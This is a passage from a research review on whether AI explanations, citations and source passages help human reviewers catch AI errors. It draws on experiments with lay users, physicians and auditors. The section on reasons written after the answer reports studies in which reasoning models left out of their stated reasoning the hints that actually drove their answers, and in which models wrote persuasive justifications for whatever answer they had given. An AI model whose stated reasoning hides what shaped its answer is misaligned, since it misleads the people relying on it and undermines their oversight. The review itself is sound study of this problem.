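The fluent paragraphs that AI tools now attach to their answers are very different from highlights and ingredient lists. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such paragraphs with 320 people online. Participants predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three in four groups also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

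Reasons in any style made no detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, whether it was right or wrong. Marusich and colleagues also timed the responses, and an exploratory analysis suggests that the more persuasive reasons slowed people down. The clock started only after the text had finished appearing word by word, so the measured times left out much of the reading. The reasons therefore probably added more time than was measured.

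*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, had a more favourable result. Written reasons raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with reasons and 40.0% when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The reasons therefore improved decisions on balance, but there was no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

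Whether a firm would want that trade depends on how much time it loses when reviewers accept a wrong draft or reject a right one. Suppose reviewers behaved the same way with 100 AI drafts, ten of them wrong. With reasons, they would accept about four more of the right drafts but also 0.23 more of the wrong ones, so they would not catch more errors. If each accepted error loses the firm ten hours, as in the pricing example earlier, the extra errors would take up about 140 minutes. The reasons would then be worthwhile if rejecting a right draft wastes more than about 33 minutes, which is plausible for a tax memo. But the data are also compatible with reasons reducing the share of wrong advice that people override by about eight percentage points, which would raise the break-even point to nearly two hours.

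*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that comes closer to professional judgment. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons. Both groups with AI did better than those working alone. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the AI's recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

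A later version of the paper is more critical of written reasons. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), that version reports that evaluators who saw reasons were especially likely to follow the AI when it wrongly rejected an idea. The researchers attribute this to people "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A rejection counts as wrong if an expert panel would have advanced the idea, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

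### Faster decisions

Few of these experiments compared how long people took, so they provide little evidence on whether reasons reduce the work of reviewing AI answers. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, measured both time and accuracy, using a version of a game called Coloured Trails and a simulated radiology task. Explanations shortened completion times and often raised accuracy, although people did not find the tasks less demanding. But the explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. When an AI is usually right, people can become faster and more accurate on average just by accepting its answers faster.

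An experiment with physicians shows the same problem more clearly, although it compared two kinds of explanation and no group saw the recommendation alone. Local explanations highlighted the part of an image that most influenced the AI's advice, while global ones showed similar images from past cases. The Radiological Society of North America reports that physicians spent less time considering the advice with local explanations. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Physicians with local explanations tended to trust the AI sooner whether or not it was right, so they saved at least some of that time by scrutinizing the advice less.

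### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose that an explanation can make people less careful by making the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants judged each car themselves, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw a chart of how much each feature of the car had affected the AI's estimate. The researchers had deliberately altered some of the AI's input data, which made it wrong half the time.

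The main outcome was the "negative consultation", in which a participant abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Over twelve cars, participants did this about once on average and switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

People who found the AI more transparent trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Among people who trusted the AI and held it responsible to similar degrees, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. In the statistical model, the association through trust and responsibility is +0.428 and the direct association is −0.255. Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful changes (+0.173).

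However, the researchers randomly assigned only the charts. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so the links between those attitudes and people's decisions are only correlational. The charts had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful changes, which could be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore suggests how explanations might lead people to make harmful changes but doesn't establish that these charts did. It also doesn't show whether the charts saved time, because Matschak and colleagues report only an overall average of about 14 minutes for the task.

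The finding about responsibility is still worth testing in firms, because a reviewer who feels that the AI has already reasoned through a question may feel less need to reason through it themselves.

### Explanations that people avoid

All of these experiments showed people an explanation automatically, except the version of the meal task that required a click. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied whether people want one. The participants, 2,512 according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, acted as loan officers and made decisions about real $10,000 loans. An AI predicted which borrowers were likely to default. About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research.

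People whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people on neutral pay. The gap almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. The participants with the repayment bonus seem to have avoided information that could make the profitable choice uncomfortable. A reviewer with a filing deadline might have a similar motive to skip an explanation that could reveal a problem.

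A second experiment removed the moral conflict. The AI labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants first said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years on a full-time professional course, which is no sign of risk. This made the explanation more useful, because a label caused by the gap would be unreliable. Yet the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

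In the tax memo example, a written reason that mentioned a few classes in tax law would have revealed the false assumption to any reviewer who had seen the enrolment papers. Written reasons are probably most useful in cases like this, because they let reviewers combine the AI's assumptions with facts that only the reviewers have. Chan's participants undervalued explanations of this kind. But the research mainly concerns demand for explanations, and provides no estimate of how much review time they save or how many of an AI's errors they help people find.

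### Reasons composed after the answer

That use depends on the AI stating the assumptions it actually made. It may not do so, because a language model can write a reason after it has settled on an answer. Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its prediction first and then explain it. Each token a model writes depends on the text before it, so GPT-4o wrote the explanation to fit a prediction it had already made.

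The instructions about style hardly affected GPT-4o's predictions. It gave the same prediction in all three styles for 56 of 58 people in the income data and 55 of 58 students. The neutral and extremely persuasive reasons therefore nearly always supported the same answer, and a reader could tell almost nothing about whether that answer was right from how convincing the reason sounded.

People can also write arguments for wrong answers. For the LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues took the reasons for the right answers from a preparation book. The book had none for the wrong answers, so they wrote a logical argument for each wrong option, in the same tone and of similar length. If a competent writer can defend every option, a good argument for one option is weak evidence that it is right.

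Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

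Similar hints are common in ordinary work. A preparer may write in the prompt that the partner expects a deduction to be available. The AI might then conclude that the deduction is available and cite only the regulation as its reason.

Under Fok and Weld's theory, described in the previous section, this would matter less than whether the reviewer can verify the answer. They have a point, because a reason that omits the real cause of the AI's answer can still lead a reviewer to the right paragraph of a regulation. But the reviewer then has to read that paragraph. A reviewer who accepts the answer because the reasoning sounds careful is relying on the reason as a record of how the AI worked, and that record may be poor.

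### Were the explanations too weak or the tasks too easy?

The results of these experiments might be due to poor explanations or trivial tasks. Bansal and colleagues tested the first possibility by having a person choose the highlights for some groups. Participants rated these explanations as more helpful than the AI's, but were no more accurate with them. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) had a similar result with 274 people in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. A clearer or more pleasant explanation therefore doesn't necessarily make the answer easier to check.

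The objection that the tasks were too easy is stronger. People took about 17 seconds to judge a beer or book review, so an explanation could save them very little effort. The maze studies found a clear benefit from the drawn route only in large mazes. But explanations also didn't improve overall accuracy on the LSAT questions, which took about a minute each and which unaided people got wrong a third of the time.

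Experiments with medical professionals are a better test, and their results conflict. In one, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from images. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong AI predictions lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when the AI gave no reasons and by 21.1% when it did. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

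Physicians resisted the wrong advice much better, but adding written reasons to the prediction did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with both, a difference that was not statistically significant. With reasons, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, which could help a reviewer decide which drafts need a second look.

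In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), physicians diagnosed written cases with a language model's help. They were 7.2% more accurate when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation, and 9.7% more accurate than when it listed possible diagnoses. This is the best evidence in favour of written reasons, and it comes from trained people doing difficult work. Perhaps the steps gave physicians specific claims to compare with the case and with what they knew, whereas a general account of a skin image might not.

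An explanation may help even without text if it directs an expert to the evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which heatmaps showed radiologists which areas of an image had influenced the AI, and this roughly halved automation bias, to 17.8% of cases. But the physicians in the RSNA experiment also saw highlighted areas and did badly when the AI was wrong, so highlighting the evidence is evidently not enough if people don't examine it critically.

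In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias, and that encouraging people to verify answers is more promising. Their review covers overreliance, not how long checking takes. It excluded conference papers, such as the one by Bansal and colleagues, and included only studies of automation bias or overreliance. That restriction may have favoured studies in which explanations did badly.

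Romeo and Conti add that explanations are especially likely to create misplaced trust among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations likewise seemed most convincing to people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right. In an advisory firm, the first person to check a draft is often the junior who ran the tool. That junior may therefore be the reviewer most easily persuaded by a written reason and least able to find fault with it, and the manager then receives a draft that a colleague has already approved.

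## Experiments on citations and source passages

A written explanation gives a reviewer only the AI's own argument. A citation or source passage lets the reviewer check that argument against material the AI didn't write, so they can find an error even when the argument is persuasive.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023) was one of the first experiments to compare search results with a language model's explanations as aids to fact-checking. Si and colleagues reported that people checked claims faster with the explanations, but were more likely to accept a false claim if the model argued for it. Each group had only 16 people. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin and colleagues tested a system that picked out short stretches of the source and then wrote each sentence from them, so that a citation pointed to a few words instead of a whole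 page. People needed less time to check the result. Neither experiment compared a full document, an extract and a written explanation on the same task.

### Full document, passages or reason

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, made that comparison in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, the experiment that lent some support to the earlier worked example. In it, 162 members of the US public checked facts that an AI had extracted from three short articles about threatened animals. They marked five entries per article, such as the study's location and main finding, as correct or incorrect.

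About 30% of the entries were wrong. The researchers made the wrong entries by asking the model for plausible but incorrect answers, then editing them to match the correct ones in format and detail. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillies, a kind of grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong entry instead reported a 35% rise in breeding success.

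One group of participants had the full, searchable article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the entry, according to a standard keyword-ranking method. The third saw only a language model's one-paragraph assessment of the entry. Irons and colleagues published the averages in the first three rows below, and the other four rows are derived from them.

| | Full document | Three passages | Written reason |
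|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Derived: detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Derived: minutes per 100 answers | 76 | 55 | 42 |
| Derived: errors missed, out of 30 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Derived: right answers rejected, out of 70 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

The derivation works because a right answer that someone accepts counts towards both accuracy and acceptance. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy therefore cancels those answers out and leaves the errors caught minus the errors missed. With 30% of answers wrong,

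*detection rate = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.30) ÷ 0.60.*

For the full document, this is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 74%. The time estimates are less certain because the researchers timed only correct judgments. If people accepted wrong answers faster than they judged other answers, the written-reason group needed less than 42 minutes.

Passages saved about a quarter of the time, with no sign that people missed more errors. The difference between 74% and 81% may be chance, since Irons and colleagues report a clear difference in error detection only for the written reasons. The written reasons saved nearly half the time, but people missed more than twice as many errors with them as with the full document.

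Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were right and the written-reason group accepted nearly all of the right ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 70%.

Participants wouldn't have noticed the problem, since all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. People with written reasons rated their trust in the AI that had produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full document and 4.3 for people with passages. They also gave their aid the highest average rating for usefulness. A firm that chose between these tools by asking its staff would probably pick written reasons.

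The way the researchers produced the reasons may partly explain the result. They instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants may reasonably have taken this as a second opinion, when the model usually produced a justification for whatever answer it received. A tool that asked the model for reasons both for and against each answer might do better. Irons and colleagues cite early evidence that such explanations reduce overreliance but don't eliminate it.

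### What the saved minutes cost

Per 100 answers, reviewers given written reasons instead of passages spent about 13 fewer minutes and needlessly rejected about ten fewer answers, but missed 12 more errors. If a needless rejection wastes five minutes, written reasons are the better choice only when a missed error does less harm than losing about five minutes, and an error in a client's tax return does far more harm than that.

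People given passages also rejected 11 of the 70 right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it. A reviewer with real responsibilities would then open the full document. Doing this for every rejected answer, at 45.8 seconds each, would add about 27 minutes and bring the total to 82 minutes, which is longer than checking everything against the full document from the start.

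That calculation depends on the high error rate. If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would reject about 19 answers in every 100, 15 of them wrongly, and the total would be about 70 minutes. Reviewers who saw so few errors would probably accept answers more readily, which would save time but might also lower the detection rate.

The detection rates are close to the 85% with passages and 40% with a written reason assumed in the earlier worked example. But passages cut checking time by only 28% in this experiment, compared with more than 60% in the example, probably because a short news article doesn't take long to search.

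Suppose full re-research still costs 40 units and the other methods are cheaper by the same proportions as in this experiment. Checking with passages then costs 29 units, and checking with a written reason costs 22. With the derived detection rates, the firm still does best with passages, gaining between 11 and 12 units per draft. But the reviewer, who loses only 200 units from a missed error, now does best by not checking. So a modest time saving may not be enough to make a reviewer check, even with a tool that works well for people who use it.

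### Complex answers and other limits

The aids mattered most for answers that drew on several parts of an article. For simple entries, such as a location, all three groups were similarly accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full document were more accurate than those with written reasons. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with written reasons accepted these complex answers most often, and people with passages least often.

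This analysis was exploratory, but it is still a warning for advisory work, where a conclusion often depends on a rule in one place and an exception in another. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment by Butcher and colleagues (2024) in which using extracts was also faster than searching the full text but made people more likely to miss key information.

Several features limit how far the CSIRO experiment applies to professional review. Participants had little at stake and no expertise in the subject, and the articles were short and written for the public. Each wrong answer conflicted with the article it came from, so participants only had to check whether the text supported the claim. They did not have to decide whether a rule fitted a client's facts, which was where the tax memo failed.

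The researchers also excluded results from articles where participants had barely opened the material. For example, participants given passages or written reasons had to open them for at least four of the five entries. The experiment therefore measures how well an aid works for people who look at it, not whether people will look at it.

### When people have both a reason and a source

Many commercial tools provide both explanations and sources, so the choice between them is less stark than in the CSIRO experiment. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the combination with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictitious AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came alone, with a written explanation, with three links to web pages, or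 with both the explanation and the links.

| | Answer alone | With a reason | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| People correct when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Minutes per question when the AI was right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per question when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

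Links helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, but they also made people slower. This is consistent with the time savings in the CSIRO experiment because the two studies used different comparisons. Kim and colleagues had asked participants not to search the internet, so without links, participants had nothing to check. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants without passages had to search an article. A source adds time for a reviewer who would otherwise have accepted the answer, and saves time for one who would otherwise have looked it up.

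Adding a reason to the links removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong, but it also led people to reject fewer correct answers. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time and people behaved the same way, adding the reason would prevent about six needless rejections per 100 answers and let through 0.4 more errors. That would be a good trade unless a missed error did more than about 14 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which it easily could in tax or legal work.

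Some of the reasons contradicted themselves. For instance, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Dividing one number by the other would have shown that the answer was wrong. When a wrong answer came with an inconsistent reason like this, 69.7% of people still agreed with it, compared with 83.3% when the reason was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had such a flaw, and the researchers didn't plant them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

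The results are more encouraging when the source is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and was wrong half the time. Participants could open two documents in the same window, then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to call for more research. Some also saw written reasons for the verdict or for the AI's level of certainty.

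People used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without a written reason, 39.5% with a reason for the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant. But participants given either kind of explanation opened all the evidence documents only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for those given none.

The written reasons probably did less harm here because participants could easily compare them with the evidence. The reasons referred to specific parts of the documents, and some participants said that mismatches between the two had revealed the AI's mistakes. In the CSIRO experiment, people given a written reason couldn't open the article, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment they had to leave the page and search another website. The three experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a plausible one. Warren and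 colleagues warn that people may find it harder to spot misused evidence in longer or more complex documents.

### How often people open sources

Outside experiments, people very rarely click on the sources cited in an AI search summary, according to browsing records analysed in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center figure of 1% of visits. Many of these people probably wanted a quick answer and had little reason to check it, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an adviser who has to sign a memo would check sources.

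*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people check a chatbot's citations. Researchers from the University of Notre Dame and the accounting firm Deloitte had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants checked citations on 9.8% of the answers that had any. "Checking" meant only moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, so they must have read the sources even less often.

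The experiments counted different things, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment or data | Where the source was | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, cited in *Answer Bubbles* | Links in Google's AI summary | Visits with a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Numbered citations | Cited answers where someone pointed at a citation | 9.8% |
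| Kim and colleagues | Three links below the answer | Questions where someone clicked at least one link | 22–28% |
| Warren and colleagues | Two documents in the same window | People who opened both documents for every claim | 64% |

Individuals also varied widely around these averages. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link, while 45 clicked on at least one link in every question that had them. A firm that looked only at its average rate of checking might not notice that a few careful reviewers were doing most of it.

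Participants took 2.11 minutes per question when they clicked a link and 1.08 when they didn't. When the AI was wrong, 37.0% of those who clicked answered correctly, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the people in the two groups. Nearly two thirds of those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and generally accurate, which isn't always true of AI citations. Each link led to a web page rather than a specific passage, so participants may not have found the relevant sentence.

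The task probably affects checking as much as the layout does. Warren and colleagues asked participants directly whether to rely on the AI, which is close to what a reviewer does, and gave them up to five minutes per claim. Being observed may also matter. In a preliminary study where 16 people talked through their reasoning with a researcher, Kim and colleagues recorded a click rate of 63.8%, more than twice the rate in their online experiment.

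People report much more checking than the click records show. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the United States, and about 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes. Reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods. Only 14 respondents said they always verified. The survey and the click records can both be accurate, because someone who opens one source a month also verifies "sometimes". A firm therefore can't learn how often its reviewers open sources by asking them whether they do.

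### Trust in citations that nobody opens

Citations can raise trust in an answer even among people who never read them. Ding and colleagues showed some participants answers with random citations, which were web addresses cited in answers to other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations, but more than answers with none. One citation raised trust as much as five did. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching the web for what the chatbot had already written, so the answers were not based on them.

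People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they found, and the experiment can't show which. Either way, citations probably reassure most the people who don't open them. The cost-benefit account alone doesn't explain this effect.

The effect may be small in other settings. *When Should I Trust This?* also reports an experiment in which 5,151 people saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some versions included source icons or a statement of the AI's confidence, but these made little difference to how accurate people thought the answer was. Participants couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested only the impression the icons made.

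The study also showed that people judge an answer poorly by its appearance: participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. One wrong answer calculated the acceleration of a two-kilogram block under a force of four newtons by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing. Once the researchers revealed which answers were right, trust depended overwhelmingly on correctness, and the icons no longer had a detectable effect.

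### What makes a source cheap to use

In interviews for the same research, eight chatbot users preferred direct excerpts to bare links because excerpts took less effort to check. One said they probably wouldn't click on a source when in a rush, since they would have to do the checking themselves. Excerpts should save more time when documents are longer, so advisers checking long contracts may save more than the 28% found in the CSIRO experiment.

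But the longer a document is, the more an extract can leave out. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short medical letter from the 1980s, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic drugs. Later publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. In 2017, Leung and colleagues found that fewer than a fifth of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients. An extract could omit the same limitation, just as one from the education regulation could omit its exclusion. Showing the surrounding paragraph, with a link that opens the document at that point, would reduce the risk with little extra effort. Irons and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of supporting information but did not test a combination.

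Where the source appears on the screen also matters, though it does not always have the effect a designer might want. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. Most saw citations in one of four layouts, and the rest saw none.

| Layout | Times a person pointed at a source | Times a person clicked on one |
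|---|---|---|
| List that opened on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appeared when the mouse was over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Cards below the answer | 26.7 | Rare |
| Cards in a sidebar beside the claims | 24.0 | Rare |

People moved the pointer over visible cards far more often, although some of that was probably just the pointer crossing the screen. Clicks were rare in every layout and rarest with the card that appeared over a citation, perhaps because it already contained a short extract from the source and people saw no need to go further. Stopping there might be efficient if the extract settles the question, but careless if it doesn't. A firm therefore can't use clicks to measure checking when its tool displays the passage itself.

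People who used the sidebar also came to agree more with the position they were researching than people who saw no sources did. He and Liu interpret this as a sign that sources beside the text make it more persuasive. They did not test whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, so their experiment can't show whether the sidebar would help a reviewer detect errors.

Longer documents also take longer to check. At the CSIRO speeds, checking a memo with 40 factual claims once would take 22 minutes with passages and about 31 with the full documents, and few people check everything at that rate. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 academic peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. In the interviews, reviewers gave citations lower priority than other parts of a paper and verified only some of them. Papers at one leading computing conference now cite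 more than 80 works on average, up from about 15 in the 1980s. The reviewers were checking other researchers' papers rather than AI answers, but they also had to choose where to spend limited time.

A tool can help by linking each claim to its own passage, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work out which source supports which sentence. It can also suggest what to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each. In an experiment with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, participants verified the text more efficiently with this system than with ordinary confidence markers, and found the task less demanding. The benefit depends on the quality of the ranking, though, because a reviewer who follows it is less likely to look at an error that the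 system didn't flag.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) broke both the AI's answers and the source papers into individual claims. It then matched the two sets, marked any claim in the answer that no paper supported, and listed claims from the papers that the answer had left out. Ordinary citations can't reveal such omissions. In the tax memo, a tool like this might have shown paragraph (b) of the regulation.

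Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the system with 26 specialists from a research organisation, who used a language model to answer questions about scientific papers and then edited text the model had written. Each person did one task with the new system and one with ordinary citations. The new system gave them more information about possible errors, and they trusted the AI significantly less when using it, but they didn't change the AI's text any more than they did with ordinary citations. The researchers attribute the lack of extra editing to time pressure, a cluttered screen and the mental effort of rewriting.

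However, the experiment measured reliance by edit distance, which is based on the number of characters a person must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. This measures how much people rewrote but doesn't show whether they fixed the errors. Correcting $16,500 to $16,050 in the tax memo changes only two characters, so a reviewer who found that error would score almost the same as one who missed it.

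## Experiments with accountants, auditors and lawyers

Most participants in the experiments on written reasons and citations had no training in the subject they were judging. Accountants and lawyers know more and are responsible for the result. They may also resent a machine that does part of their job. Experiments have mostly found that auditors give AI too little weight. Trials with law students have found large time savings, but provide less evidence about the errors the students missed.

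### Auditors and the AI specialist

Company accounts contain estimates that nobody can look up, such as how much a bank will lose on loans that borrowers don't repay. Audit firms often ask their own valuation specialists for an independent estimate, and some firms are building AI systems to do the same. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors treat the two sources alike.

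An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the Big Four accounting firms, with four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All participants saw the same evidence, but some read that it came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The firm endorsed both sources in similar terms.

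The auditors had good reason to side with their firm, which had examined three property price indices, while the bank had used only the two that gave the most flattering result. But the bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change the figure. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment, and the researchers took a larger adjustment as a sign that the auditor had relied more on the firm's evidence.

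The experiment also varied how structured the bank's own method looked. In one version, the bank applied market data uniformly to all its loans. In the other, it relied on its loan officers' judgment. When the method looked structured, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $19.8 million if the evidence came from human specialists, but only $11.2 million if it came from the AI. When the method looked unstructured, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditors therefore discounted the AI's evidence mainly when the bank's own method looked structured, even though managers could bias either method.

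The difference between the structured and unstructured versions was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded 29 people who misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and so little experience would probably be much less typical today.

### Does a fuller explanation remove the discount?

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, ran an experiment with 98 audit managers who had about seven years' experience. A fictional insurer had set aside $560 million for claims, while the audit firm's specialist, either human or AI, put the figure at $588 million. The gap came mainly from different forecasts of travel after the pandemic. The insurer forecast that travel would stay 16% below its old level, and the specialist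 forecast 10%.

Every manager received a memo outlining the specialist's method and assumptions. A more specific version added a section on the factors behind the travel forecast. The table shows the average adjustments in both experiments, where full reliance on the specialist would mean an adjustment of $28 million.

| Participants | Version of the case | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
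| 170 audit seniors | Bank's method less structured | $22.1m | $19.9m |
| 170 audit seniors | Bank's method more structured | $19.8m | $11.2m |
| 98 audit managers | Less specific explanation | $19.2m | $12.8m |
| 98 audit managers | More specific explanation | $15.7m | $16.7m |

Managers gave the AI much less weight than the human specialist when the memo was brief, but treated the two about equally when it was more detailed. They also seem to have relied less on the human specialist when given more detail, which suggests that the detail did not simply make the estimate more persuasive. Commerford and Holman conclude that it led managers to judge the evidence instead of its source.

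This result is encouraging for written reasons, but fragile. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither the rise for the AI nor the fall for the human was clearly more than chance on its own. The managers also couldn't check whether people would travel more, so the extra section gave them assumptions to consider but no source that settled the question.

A bigger problem is that the experiment included no faulty estimates. The fuller memo raised the average adjustment managers made on the AI's evidence by about $3.9 million, which is an improvement if the AI was right. If the AI had misread the travel data, the same memo might have made their adjustments less accurate.

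The experiment also does not show whether the explanation saved time. The managers took a median of about 23 minutes over the whole task. Commerford and Holman used completion times to exclude participants, including 13 of the original 112 who finished in under 11 minutes, the least time a fast reader would need for the case materials.

### Threatened expertise

Some of the discounting may have little to do with the evidence. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) summarise two experiments they published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. They asked experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skill and others about their weakest.

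Next, the auditors assessed a discount rate that a client's managers had proposed for a valuation. The rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told every auditor so. The advice differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

Auditors who had just written about their weakest skill gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill did not discount the advice.

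Moone (2026) reports in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* that the researchers recruited participants through major audit firms in the Netherlands and ran the experiments in person, on paper. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Peecher and colleagues report that auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-based advice more weight than this group did. This suggests that auditors may discount AI somewhat even when nobody has just reminded them of their weaknesses.

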